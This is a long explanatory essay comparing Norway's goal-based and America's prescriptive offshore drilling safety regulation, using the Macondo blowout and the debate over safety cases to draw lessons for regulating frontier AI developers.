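# What goal-based offshore safety regulation teaches about frontier AI safety cases

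## Wells, regulators and written safety arguments

Norway's safety rules for offshore oil and gas drilling mostly set the level of safety a company must reach and leave the company to choose, document and check its method. The United States more often prescribes the method. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have begun to write safety arguments for their own models, which is closer to Norway's approach. Offshore regulators have decades of experience with that approach, and investigators have publicly examined its failures, including the 2004 blowout on the Snorre A platform. AI regulators now face the question of whether companies that write safety arguments for their own hazardous operations catch dangers they did not expect, and the offshore findings are relevant to it.

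### Keeping a well under control

Oil and gas sit in porous rock, under pressure from the water and rock above, and a well gives them a path to the surface. Drillers call an unplanned flow into the well a kick. If nobody stops a kick, it can become a blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas from the well.

The first defence is drilling mud, a dense fluid that the crew pumps down the drillpipe and back up through the gap around it. The pressure of the mud at any depth is its density times gravity times the height of the column above. The crew has to keep that pressure inside a window:

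pore pressure (the push of the fluids in the rock) < mud pressure < fracture pressure (the point at which the rock cracks)

If the mud pressure falls below the window, oil and gas enter the well. If it rises above the window, the rock cracks and mud drains into it, which lowers the mud column and its pressure, so the well may still kick.

The US Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 1* (2014), on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, clearly explains the other defences for lay readers. When the mud pressure nears the limit of the weakest exposed rock, the crew lines the hole with steel pipe, called casing, and pumps cement into the gap between pipe and rock. It can then use heavier mud and drill on. Each new casing has to fit inside the last, so a well can take only a few before it becomes too narrow. When a rig leaves a well for a time, the crew seals it with plugs of cement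 or metal. The blowout preventer is a stack of heavy closing devices on top of the well. Some of its parts close around the drillpipe, some close an open hole, and some cut through the pipe and seal the well. The one under the Deepwater Horizon stood nearly 57 feet tall and weighed about 400 tons.

That rig was finishing the Macondo well for BP in April 2010. The cement at the bottom had not sealed off the oil and gas. The crew tested the cement by lowering the pressure above it and watching for a response. The pressure rose, a sign of a leak, but after several attempts the crew accepted the result as a pass. They then began replacing the drilling mud with seawater, which is lighter, before setting a plug near the top. Oil and gas flowed up the well for almost an hour before anyone acted. By the time the crew closed the blowout preventer, gas was already above it. The explosions and fire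 that followed killed 11 people.

### Barriers, and why a well needs two

Each of these defences is a barrier, a physical or organisational measure that stops a hazard from becoming an accident or limits the harm. Norway's offshore safety regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), was called the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA) until 2024. It counts people and their actions as parts of a barrier, along with equipment, so a working sensor that nobody watches is not a barrier. PSA's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) gives the example of controlling pressure in a well, where sensors take readings and mudloggers and drillers watch them and respond.

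Havtil's *§ 5 Barriers* requires a company that needs more than one barrier to keep them independent enough that a single fault cannot disable several at once. Norwegian engineers derive from the regulations a general rule that a well needs two barriers, as NTNU's *Integrity assessment of oil and gas wells* explains. The primary barrier holds back the oil and gas at all times, and the secondary barrier takes over if the primary one fails. If either barrier fails, Havtil's *§ 85 Well barriers* forbids any work in the well except to restore that barrier.

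Some invented numbers show why independence matters. Suppose each of two barriers fails once in every 100 times the crew needs it. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a shared fault, such as a bad test or a dead power supply, disables both once in 1,000 times, they fail together at least ten times as often, and improving either barrier on its own will not help much.

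On paper, Macondo had three barriers: mud, cement and a blowout preventer. The crew removed the mud because it trusted the cement, and it trusted the cement because of one misread test. Closing the blowout preventer in time depended on the same people noticing a flow that they had just ruled out.

### One requirement, written both ways

Goal-based regulation, which lawyers also call functional or performance-based, sets the safety result a company must achieve and lets the company choose the method. Prescriptive regulation specifies the equipment, method or limit, so an inspector can check compliance directly.

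In Norway, Havtil's *Specific requirements for testing of blowout preventer and other pressure control equipment* obliges companies to maintain the equipment, "including pressure and function testing". The regulation doesn't specify a test interval, pressure or duration. An attached guideline refers companies to industry standards, among them NORSOK D-010, the Norwegian industry's standard for well integrity. A company that follows the recommended standard has met the requirement. If it prefers another method, it must document that the method works at least as well, according to Havtil's *Safety and responsibility*, the regulator's guide to its regime.

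The American version is *§ 250.737 What are the BOP system testing requirements?* in the eCFR, the online federal code. The company must pressure-test the system before 14 days have passed since the last test, though the limit for one component, the blind shear ram, is 30 days. Each test starts at low pressure, between 250 and 350 pounds per square inch, and then moves to high pressure. The equipment must normally hold each pressure for five minutes, and the company must record this on a chart or digital log. An inspector can check most of these requirements in an afternoon from the test records and their dates.

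The 14-day limit provides certainty, but a research report for the US offshore safety regulator, BSEE (2023), pointed out that it conflicts with the industry's own standard, which has a 21-day interval. Under the federal code, BSEE will now approve a 21-day interval for a company that submits a suitable plan for monitoring the equipment, with continuous sensor readings, failure tracking and quarterly reports. This exception makes room for the operator's own argument. Norway's rule on blowout preventers also sets a fixed interval, requiring a complete overhaul every five years.

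Real regimes mix goals and specific rules. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about AI, where regulators choose a place on the spectrum between principles and rules and may choose differently for each requirement. Requirements can also move along that spectrum over time. At the time of the Macondo blowout, US regulations set no minimum gap between mud pressure and fracture pressure, although drillers commonly kept the mud's density at least 0.5 pounds per gallon below the level that would fracture the rock. The federal code now requires that margin, but companies may use another value if they justify it (eCFR, *Oil and Gas Drilling Operations*).

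The two systems differ more sharply over whether the regulator must approve a departure. An American operator needs approval beforehand, whereas a Norwegian operator documents its alternative and is responsible for it. Havtil may or may not review that document in an audit.

### Internal control is not a safety case

Norway requires each company to run, document and check its own system for meeting safety requirements, a duty called internal control. The duty falls most heavily on the operator, the company that runs a field for its licence holders. The operator must analyse how accidents could arise, set up barriers against them, keep the analysis up to date and make sure its contractors comply. Havtil audits this system, mainly through random samples.

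Before certain steps, such as exploration drilling or starting to use a new facility, the operator must also obtain a consent. Havtil defines this as a formal expression of confidence that the company can carry out the activity prudently and within the regulations. A consent does not approve equipment or procedures, on the reasoning that approval would shift responsibility from the company to the state. The regulator's confidence therefore rests largely on what the company has told it. The same is true for mobile rigs, which need a separate acknowledgement of compliance. The Norwegian Shipowners' Association's *Handbook for Acknowledgement of Compliance (AoC)* (2024) explains that the authorities grant it based on the applicant's information and their own follow-up of the applicant.

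A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the United Kingdom, the operator of an offshore installation must put that argument into one document, and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), must accept it before the installation may operate. *Comparison of HSE Regulations of UKCS & NCS* (Moody and Ringøen, 2023), written by British and Norwegian officials, compares the two countries' regimes. Both set goals, but Norway requires consent for well operations on mobile facilities, while HSE does not issue consents for well operations.

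The two models differ in a way that matters here, although people often treat them as one. A Norwegian operator produces much of the material that a safety case would contain, such as risk analyses, barrier strategies and performance requirements, but it does not have to produce a single argument that somebody outside the company must accept or reject. A Norwegian accident is therefore direct evidence about internal control but only indirect evidence about safety cases.

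### A safety case for an AI model

The safety case carries over to AI with little change. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) build one from objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope within which the argument holds, and they presume the system unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In a simple example, the developer claims that a model is safe enough for public release. The argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, because it lacks the necessary abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The evidence is a set of tests in which the model fails at those tasks, along with reports from outside experts who tried to draw the abilities out. The scope might allow a limited amount of further training, beyond which the developer must write a new case.

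Every step in such an argument can hold even if the list of dangerous abilities is missing one. Buhl and colleagues include a report on risk identification in the evidence for this reason, but the report is only as good as the search behind it. They also acknowledge critics who think safety cases give false assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence from any industry that safety cases work.

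### What "unanticipated" can mean

An unanticipated hazard is one that is absent from the plan in use. That covers some very different situations.

A plan can omit a hazard that is well known in the industry, as happened at Macondo. A 2007 government study had found that cementing was the most common contributing factor in US offshore blowouts between 1992 and 2006. Yet the CSB found no explicit risk assessment for the procedure that BP finally used to close up the well, and nobody in management had given the crew criteria for passing or failing the cement test. A fixed rule or a competent outsider reading the plan could have caught this. US regulators made the test compulsory after the accident.

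Someone in the company may know of a hazard that the people making the decisions don't know about. For example, an engineer may remember that a length of casing leaks, but the planning team has never met the engineer. An outsider who reads only the plan will probably miss the leak, because the plan doesn't mention it. Somebody has to talk to the engineer or test the casing. Norwegian law gives workers who face a risk a part in the decisions about it, which is meant to bring out such knowledge.

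Finally, a hazard may be unknown to everyone. PSA accepts that no company can be certain of having identified every possible incident, so it calls for barriers with enough margin to work when events depart somewhat from the assumptions. Truly unknown hazards are probably rarer than they seem just after an accident. BP met unexpectedly weak rock at the bottom of Macondo, for example, but drillers know that rock can be weaker than forecast. Unknown hazards may be more common in AI, if Schuett and colleagues are right that its risks are poorly understood and changing fast.

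### Where the three positions part

Supporters of goal-based regulation argue that the company knows its own operation best, so the state should set the goal, hold the company accountable and supervise how it manages itself. Supporters of prescriptive regulation counter that a company's paperwork is weak evidence about its equipment, and they want specified measures that inspectors check on site. Others would keep the operator's written argument but have an independent reviewer try to refute it, with the power to stop the work if they succeed.

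Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether the company's better knowledge outweighs its interest in not finding problems, whether inspectors can write rules fast enough for a changing technology, and whether a regulator who knows less than the company can tell a good argument from a bad one. Another question is what happens to a careful argument when the plan changes late, as at Macondo, where BP considered numerous versions of its procedure in the last week or so. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with high-level principles for frontier AI, under close oversight, partly because they assume that regulators are better placed to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. They add that relying more on rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

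## The case for setting goals: how Norway regulates

Norway's first offshore safety regulations, issued in 1975, were detailed rules, and by 1979 the country had started to move away from them. The present regime is largely a response to what the regulator thought had gone wrong in those four years.

### From inspection to internal control

When drilling began on the Norwegian shelf in 1966, Norway had no offshore safety regulations. The government assumed that companies would follow recognised norms, which were mostly American. Parliament created a regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, in 1972, and the directorate issued regulations for drilling in 1975 and for production in 1976. The regulations set detailed requirements, and inspectors checked installations against them. According to *Milestones for safety*, a history by the regulator, now called Havtil, companies came to rely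 on the inspectors' demands and orders and did not take full responsibility for their decisions.

In April 1977 a well on the Ekofisk 2/4 Bravo platform blew out. Nobody died or was seriously injured, but the blowout showed Norwegians that a major offshore accident could happen. Investigators named a lack of expertise as one of the direct causes, and the government put large sums into safety research. In 1979 the directorate published guidelines on internal control, which emphasised that the companies were responsible for safety. Its inspectors began to look less at technical details and more at how each company managed itself, and the directorate gradually replaced specific rules with goals.

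In 1980 the Alexander L. Kielland, a floating platform that housed offshore workers, capsized and killed 123 people. The investigation drew attention to how many agencies regulated such structures and how unclear the boundaries between them were. From June 1985 the directorate was the lead regulator for fixed and floating installations, and several other agencies gave it technical advice only when it asked. It condensed their overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules into 14 regulations, each on a technical subject, which took effect in 1992. Organizing the rules this way suited inspecting equipment better than supervising management, so another reform in the early 2000s rearranged them by the main functions in a company's operations. The directorate's safety work passed to PSA, now Havtil, in 2004.

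The Bravo and Kielland accidents are weak evidence against detailed rules. Bravo blew out two years after the first drilling regulations, in a young industry, and a shortage of expertise is dangerous under any kind of rule. The internal control guidelines came out before the Kielland disaster, which mainly changed how the state divided the work among its agencies. The way companies behaved under the early rules is better evidence against them, but it comes mainly from the regulator that later abandoned those rules.

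### From the law to an industry standard

Havtil describes Norway's offshore safety rules as having four levels: law, regulations, guidelines and industry standards. The regulations mostly state goals. A guideline to each section explains how a company can meet the goal, often by naming a standard. The industry writes the standards, including the NORSOK series for the Norwegian shelf. Havtil sits on some of the standards committees as an observer and is responsible for judging whether the standards are good enough to cite.

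That judgement matters because the standards serve commercial ends as well as safety. A PSA presentation on NORSOK D-010, the well integrity standard, lists aims for NORSOK standards that include being available as references for regulations, being cost-effective, and making the Norwegian sector attractive to investors.

A company may follow the cited standard or document an equally good alternative, as Havtil explains in *§ 24 Use of recognised standards*. Where a guideline uses "should" to recommend a solution, a company that chooses an alternative doesn't have to show its documentation to the authorities. "Can" marks an option that the authorities already regard as equal, such as a maritime standard in place of a NORSOK one. A company should not combine parts of different standards unless it can document that the result is equally safe, presumably because it could otherwise pick the least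 demanding part of each.

The guidelines cite each standard by date and revision number. Revised standards normally apply to new facilities, and a company should also use them when it substantially rebuilds an old one. If it keeps to the old standard in a rebuild, it needs a safety reason, such as a risk created by fitting new solutions to an old design. A few regulations make a particular standard binding because it is important that everyone meets the requirement the same way.

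In practice, this arrangement lets an inspector compare a Norwegian well with a fairly detailed standard, which answers the objection that a goal like "be safe" gives inspectors nothing to check. It also makes the rules more complex. *Past Regulation Experiences vs. Contemporary Challenges in Resource-Based Industries and Technologies?* (Hagen, Engen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy of overlapping norms that now includes regulations, legal standards, industry standards, companies' internal standards and codified best practice.

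### One requirement, followed to the platform

The rule on well barriers shows how regulation, guideline and standard work together. Havtil requires "tested well barriers with sufficient independence" during drilling and well activities. The regulation doesn't specify which barriers to use or what counts as passing a test. The guideline lists the chapters of NORSOK D-010 that a company should use to meet the requirement. D-010 divides a barrier into elements, such as casing or cement, and sets acceptance criteria for each.

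Suppose an operator is drilling a well with mud as the primary barrier. Its engineers use D-010 to list the elements of both barriers and write the acceptance criteria into the drilling programme. The crew on the platform tests the elements against those criteria and records the results. Under the guideline, the crew must also have enough drilling fluid and material at hand to maintain the mud column.

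When the drilling team finishes and hands the well to the production team, somebody must test, verify and document the state of the barriers. This duty applies between units on the same platform as well as between companies. The rule helps guard against hazards that one group knows about and the next does not, because it forces a check when knowledge is easily lost.

Now suppose the operator wants to seal the well with a new material that D-010 doesn't cover, and so has to document that the seal is good enough. Its engineers have to work out how the material could fail, since no standard lists the ways. For this they depend on the operator's risk analysis. Havtil requires such analyses to identify possible accidents, find what could trigger them, trace how they would develop and assess the uncertainty in the results. This duty is broad, but fulfilling it depends on how well people can imagine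 what might go wrong, which the regulation can't ensure.

### Permission before the work starts

Before drilling, an operator needs a consent from Havtil, which expresses the regulator's confidence in the planned activity and gives it a chance to ask questions first. The operator applies well before the planned start. Under Havtil's *§ 26 Contents of applications for consent*, it must describe the activity, its schedule, and the management systems and governing documents that apply. It must also list any exemptions it already holds from the safety rules and assess how they affect the new work. Major modifications and running a facility beyond its design life also need a consent. In a typical entry on its public list, *Consents*, Havtil allows the company Okea to use the rig Deepsea Nordkapp to drill a pilot hole in the North Sea.

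Mobile rigs move between operators, so Havtil assesses much of the rig once. Its acknowledgement of compliance covers the rig's technical condition and the organisation and safety management of the company that applies for it. When an operator later seeks consent to use the rig, Havtil bases its decision partly on the acknowledgement.

If the assumptions behind a consent change significantly, Havtil can require a new one before the work continues, according to the regulator's *§ 25 Consent requirements for certain activities*. But the operator will usually know about the change first. Havtil makes the operator responsible for checking, throughout the activity, that the preconditions for the consent still hold, and for correcting any problems on its own initiative. Havtil will therefore review a late change to a well plan only if someone at the company recognises that the change is significant,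 or if Havtil happens to be checking at the time.

### Audits, orders and shutdowns

Havtil audits where it thinks the risk is highest. It usually gives notice and meets managers and employees before going offshore, where it also talks separately with the employees' safety representatives. The auditors then take samples. Their published report lists any nonconformities (breaches of the regulations), and the company must explain how it will deal with them.

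Most cases go no further than this exchange, because Havtil prefers dialogue to punishment. For a serious breach it can issue a legally binding order, usually after giving the company notice. It can impose a coercive fine to enforce an order, and administrative fines for serious and repeated breaches of the working environment rules. In acute danger it can halt the activity at once. PSA used that power in 2017 on the Goliat platform in the Barents Sea because of faults in the electrical system. Norway's Auditor General has since criticised the regulator as too reluctant to use its stronger powers.

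Whether auditing a management system improves safety depends a good deal on how auditors do it. Hagen and colleagues report Havtil's experience that audits worked best when it raised the same topics with several companies over time, and that checking whether required measures work is useful in addition to reading about them. The same paper cites two studies of NVE, the Norwegian water and energy regulator, with conflicting results. A study of 113 hydropower and fish-farming businesses concluded that environmental supervision had no effect, while a study of cybersecurity at 30 large energy companies concluded that supervision had worked. Neither concerned oil wells, so they are weak evidence about Havtil, but they suggest that internal control with audits can fail to change what companies do.

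### Workers who can stop the job

Employees elect safety representatives, also called safety delegates, who can halt dangerous work without first persuading management. Under the Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, a representative may halt work that puts employees' life or health in immediate danger if the danger can't be averted any other way. The representative must report the halt and the reason to the employer without delay, but is not liable for the company's losses. Idle rigs are expensive, so few representatives would use the power without that protection.

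Under Havtil's *§ 35 Right of the responsible safety delegate to stop dangerous work*, a delegate offshore demands that the person in charge halt the operation. It must stop immediately unless the delegate accepts an alternative measure. This protects against hazards missing from the plan, because the delegate can act on what is happening on deck. It helps less with a bad plan that nobody has started to carry out, because the danger is not yet immediate. In that case, the delegate has to rely on workers' general right to take part in decisions about risks they face.

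Unions and employers also take part in regulation. They discuss proposed rules with the regulator in the Regulatory Forum, and since 2001 they have met in the Safety Forum, which the head of the regulator chairs, to discuss major accident risk and the working environment. In the 1990s, mergers and outsourcing raised concerns that the industry was becoming less safe. The regulator, companies and unions together developed an annual survey, known as RNNP, that combines data on near misses and barriers with questionnaires to employees. Havtil credits the survey with ending long disputes over whether risk was rising or falling.

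### Risk as uncertainty

The regulator's guidelines used to define risk as a combination of probability and consequence. Since 2015 they have defined it as "the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty". PSA's *clarification of the risk concept* says that the new wording added no requirements. It was meant to make companies ask whether the assumptions and knowledge behind their numbers were sound. Bjørnar Heide, who led the work, warned that companies that understood a situation too narrowly could expect surprises.

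Suppose two operators each estimate a one in 10,000 chance of a blowout. One bases the figure on thousands of similar wells, while the other is drilling in the Arctic and bases it on wells in warmer waters. If risk is only probability and consequence, the two wells carry the same risk, even though the second estimate could be badly wrong.

*Implementing an uncertainty-based risk conceptualisation in the context of environmental risk assessment* (2019) writes the fuller description as

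risk description = (C′, Q, K), with Q = (P, SoK)

C′ stands for the specified consequences, Q for a measure of the uncertainty about them, and K for the background knowledge behind both. Q consists of the probabilities P and SoK, a judgement of the strength of the knowledge supporting them. In the example, the operators agree on C′ and P but differ on K and SoK.

The paper then examines the method that Norwegian companies had long used to assess the environmental risk of large oil spills. One version of it calculates how often damage of a given severity will occur in a square of sea:

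frequency of damage = frequency of a release × probability that oil reaches the square, given a release × probability of that damage, given that oil reaches it

With invented values of 1 in 10,000, 0.2 and 0.1, the answer is two in a million. The method modelled the movement of the oil and the damage in detail, but it took the frequency of a release from historical data and did not model the causes. If the true frequency on a particular platform is ten times the historical one, the answer is ten times too low, even if the simulation of drifting oil is accurate. A hazard missing from the plan would probably affect the release frequency.

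The 2015 definition can lead an analyst to admit that the knowledge is weak, but it can't reveal what is missing. Two other parts of the regime cover what to do about weak knowledge. Under Havtil's *§ 11 Risk reduction principles*, a company that knows too little about a solution's effects must choose one that reduces the uncertainty. A memorandum by PSA (2018) calls robustness a key requirement because changes and surprises can occur. Under both, companies are expected to prepare for hazards they haven't identified, which a list of known hazards would not achieve on its own.

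### Why defenders prefer goals

Havtil's central argument for setting goals is that only the company has the detailed knowledge, authority and resources to keep an operation safe. An inspector who visits a platform for a few days can't match that. If the state dictates the details, managers may start to treat safety as the inspector's responsibility, as Havtil believes they did in the 1970s. Havtil refuses to approve equipment for the same reason.

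Defenders also argue that goals go out of date more slowly than specifications. A requirement for independent, tested barriers still makes sense when a company invents a new kind of barrier, whereas a rule that names the old equipment may forbid something better. The regulator still has to revise its rules, and Havtil's *All regulations* shows amendments to the rules for offshore activities in almost every year from 2012 to 2024. But much of the technical detail is in guidelines and standards, which experts can revise without rewriting the goal.

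Section 11 requires a company to do more than follow specific rules. The company must meet the minimum level of safety whatever it costs, and it can't use a risk calculation to excuse itself from a specific requirement. It must then reduce risk further, unless the cost would be significantly disproportionate to the benefit. The company is therefore still legally responsible for hazards that no rule mentions, whereas under a purely prescriptive system, an operator that has followed every rule has done its duty, even if its engineers know of a danger the rules don't cover.

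This argument is stronger on responsibility for hazards than on finding them. The duty to reduce risk gives a company a reason to act on the dangers it has found, and probably some reason to search for others. But it also makes a hazard expensive once it is found. A company under time pressure may not search very hard, and it may be comfortable stopping once it has followed a cited standard, because that normally satisfies the law. Much then depends on whether someone other than the project's managers is also looking for hazards.

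For that reason, the model's defenders do not claim it would work anywhere. Havtil calls trust between employers, employees and government a precondition, and expects that losing it would lead to more detailed control and more inspections. Companies have to be competent, so the authorities assess newcomers before they can hold a licence or operate a field. Employees need a real chance to be heard, because a company that chooses its own solutions settles many safety questions locally. Norway's strong unions help to secure that chance. The regulator needs its own specialists in wells, structures and cybersecurity to judge what companies tell it. Openness also helps. Havtil publishes its audit and investigation reports, and fully or partly refuses only about 3 per cent of document requests.

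### The same argument for AI

Two papers from 2024, both early contributions, make a similar case for frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with precise rules and conclude that neither is better in the abstract. They list six conditions that favour safety cases:

| Condition | Why it favours safety cases |
|---|---|
| Experts don't know which precise actions would make the system safe enough | Rules might demand measures that are useless or insufficient |
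| Rules are slow to change | Outdated practices could become fixed in law |
| Developers know much more than regulators | Developers can identify suitable measures more efficiently |
| The activity is high-risk | The extra cost of compliance is more likely to be worth paying |
| Few developers fall under the requirement | Total costs stay low and reviewers can be thorough |
| Those developers are well resourced | They can bear the cost and the legal uncertainty |

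They think frontier AI probably meets most of these conditions. They say only that the risk may be high, because experts disagree about it, and they are unsure whether the number of frontier developers will stay small. They also concede that outsiders can scrutinise a public rule more easily than a long, technical and perhaps confidential safety case, that enforcement depends more on the regulator's judgement, and that a weak case may sometimes pass. Using safety cases may be inadvisable if governments don't build the capacity to review them. They suggest that regulators could learn what works from the best safety cases and then turn those practices into precise rules for later systems of similar capability.

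Schuett and colleagues reach a similar position after considering nine possible requirements individually. They would already write fairly specific rules about what developers must report to governments, since officials know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. Rules on identifying AI-generated material could also be fairly specific, because standards from other fields exist. They would set only broad requirements for tests of dangerous capabilities, because the science is young and a developer's staff know best how to draw out what their model can do. Schuett and colleagues expect the regime to rely more on rules as good practice emerges and regulators gain experience.

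Norway moved the other way, from detailed rules to goals, and they note that American nuclear regulation did too, to some extent. The two paths may be less opposed than they look, because mature offshore practice in Norway usually becomes a standard such as D-010, while the regulation above it remains a goal. AI regulators could do the same and keep the developer's wider duty to reduce risk, though they would need standards worth citing.

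A more serious difference is that Norway's approach assumes trust, whereas Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. They admit that this mismatch could count for or against detailed rules, since a company may abuse its discretion under a principle or exploit the gaps in a rule. They would keep requirements flexible, as Norway does, but have regulators and independent third parties oversee developers closely, perhaps with some officials working permanently in the developers' offices. This oversight would be much more intrusive than Havtil's announced audits.

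Later proposals develop the idea in different ways. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) builds on Schuett and colleagues to propose principles-based requirements for Britain, which a regulator could adapt as the technology changes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require checks before a model is trained. At first, developers would notify the government of large training runs. Later, they might have to submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve the run, which is the kind of state approval that Norway avoids offshore. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) rethinks the foundations of the safety case for frontier AI.

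## The case for fixed rules and direct inspection

Norway depends on companies to look for their own hazards and to be honest about what they find. Critics prefer fixed rules that inspectors can check. The United States regulated offshore drilling largely through such rules before 2010, so the Macondo blowout is the main test of their view.

### What fixed rules do well

A fixed rule applies the lesson of one company's accident to every other company, and companies do not reliably pass on such lessons themselves. Four months before the Macondo blowout, the crew of a Transocean rig in British waters replaced drilling mud with seawater after the well passed a pressure test, and oil and gas entered the well. British law already required safety cases. Transocean also owned the Deepwater Horizon, but it had not told that rig's crew the crucial lessons of the near miss, according to the *Chief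 Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. A rule on watching the well during that step would have applied to the Deepwater Horizon whether or not Transocean passed the lesson on.

Fixed rules also hold every company to the same standard, whatever its expertise or finances. Under goal-based regulation, a company with few specialists still writes its own risk analysis, probably a poor one, and a company short of money can argue that its well needs less protection than a competitor's. A fixed rule such as a minimum test pressure leaves less room for poor analysis or that kind of argument.

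Checking whether a company followed a rule takes less trust and less skill than judging its safety argument. An inspector can read a pressure chart without knowing whether the manager is honest, but needs deep knowledge of wells to notice that a long risk analysis has left something out. Courts, unions and journalists can use a public rule too.

Fixed rules still depend on their writers to think of the hazard, so they work best against dangers that someone in the industry has already met. Direct inspection can go a little further, because an inspector who tests a length of casing may find a leak that only one engineer knew about, if something leads the inspector to test that casing.

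### Leveson's objection to arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) is the best-known engineering critique of safety cases. Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, worries mainly about confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. An engineer asked to show that a system is safe will look for tests it passes, and has little reason to continue once there are enough of them to make a convincing document. If the task were instead to find out how the system could kill someone, the engineer would look in different places and keep looking after the first tests went well.

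The usual example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, said that the safety case, which the military had outsourced in 2004–05, missed obvious risks (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had too little input from the people who operated it, and the auditors checked only the process. He called the result "paper safety".

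The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the same problem as a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe. Offshore safety cases show signs of this. According to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, they now run to 400 to 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

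Peter Wilkinson, who regulated the North Sea for Britain's HSE from 1991 to 2001 and later helped design Australia's offshore regulator, wrote a detailed reply, *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts the point about confirmation bias but says that this is why Britain and Australia have a regulator challenge each safety case. He considers the Nimrod regime seriously flawed and therefore a poor guide to other regimes. He also argues that fixed rules rest on the assumption that a company that follows them will be safe, which is equally hard to prove.

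Leveson compares safety cases with the US Navy's approach to submarines. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme that sets requirements for the parts that keep water out and demands physical evidence that each boat meets them. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. Wilkinson replies that the Navy runs a few classes of similar boats, whereas offshore companies run many kinds of installation, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. That seems right, and it suggests that regulators should use fixed rules only where the regulated systems are similar enough for one rule to fit them all.

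Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about results. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases and goals, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. National fatality rates are hard to compare. Both acknowledge, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins do, that there is little rigorous evidence. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that safety cases improved the identification of hazards. For some companies, preparing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations so systematically. The review is relevant evidence, but it was about perceived benefits, and companies may be poor judges of what they have missed.

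Leveson argues more convincingly against one-sided safety cases than for fixed rules as the cure. A committee that writes rules can have the same bias, and its reasoning may be harder to inspect. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes a standard as a kind of generic safety case for a whole class of systems. Committee members presumably argue about why the required evidence is enough, but they generally do not write the argument down. An inspector may then be unable to tell when a rule no longer fits the conditions in which companies use it.

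### American offshore rules before 2010

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated American offshore drilling from 1982. Before drilling, an operator needed MMS approval of a permit application that set out the planned casing, cement, mud and blowout preventer. If the plan changed significantly, the operator applied for a permit to modify it. The American regulator saw more of the well plan than Norway's does, because a Norwegian consent does not approve the equipment or procedures.

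The rules set many numerical requirements. For example, *Outer Continental Shelf; oil, gas, and sulfur operations*, a revision of the drilling rules, required cement in the gap around certain casing to reach at least 500 feet above the casing's lower end and 500 feet above each zone the company had to isolate. It put the pressure tests for casing into a table to make them easier to follow. Inspectors flew to the rigs with a checklist of possible violations, which also specified whether to issue a warning or shut something down.

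Even this system had some flexibility. The Minerals Management Service's *Postlease Operations Safety* let operators propose alternatives if they could show they performed at least as well. Company-wide safety management systems, the centre of the Norwegian approach, were voluntary.

### What the rules covered at Macondo

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave the Macondo well sealed until BP was ready to produce from it, a step called temporary abandonment. Federal rules covered some of the decisions involved and not others:

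| Decision | Federal rule at the time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| How high to pump the cement | Minimum heights in feet | The cement did not seal off the oil and gas |
| Whether the cement mixture was good enough | No detailed testing requirements | Some of the contractor's own tests had shown the mixture to be unstable |
| Whether to test the seal by lowering the pressure | No requirement and no procedure | The crew ran the test and misread it |
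| Where to set the upper plug | Within 1,000 feet of the seabed, unless the regulator agreed otherwise | BP got permission to set it about 3,300 feet down |
| Whether the blowout preventer worked | Regular pressure tests | The crew closed it too late |

The third row, the negative pressure test, matters most. The crew lowers the pressure in the well to roughly what it will be once the heavy mud is gone. If the seal is good, the pressure stays at that level.

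During the test at Macondo, the pressure in the drillpipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. The crew saw no flow from the kill line, a narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. Both pipes connected to the same space in the well, so their readings should have matched. Some experienced crew members suggested that mud above the blowout preventer was pressing down on its seal and raising the drillpipe reading. BP's supervisors accepted this theory, which the Chief Counsel's Report calls implausible on its face. A thick fluid pumped between the mud and the seawater may have clogged the kill line, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*. The article adds that BP and Transocean had no internal procedures for running or interpreting the test and had not formally trained their staff in it.

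A rule that counted any rise in pressure as a failed test might have prevented the disaster. Requiring the test alone would have changed nothing, because the crew ran it anyway.

Advance permission did not help much either. On 16 April, four days before the blowout, BP applied for a permit to modify its plan, and MMS approved it. The plan called for a deep plug, so the crew would have to replace more of the mud with seawater before setting it, which left the well depending on the cement alone. No rule covered negative pressure tests or this combination of steps, so a reviewer had little to check the plan against. BP then changed the procedure again, and its supervisors on the rig first saw the final version on the morning of the blowout. The Chief Counsel's team found that BP had not adequately identified or addressed the risks that these late changes created.

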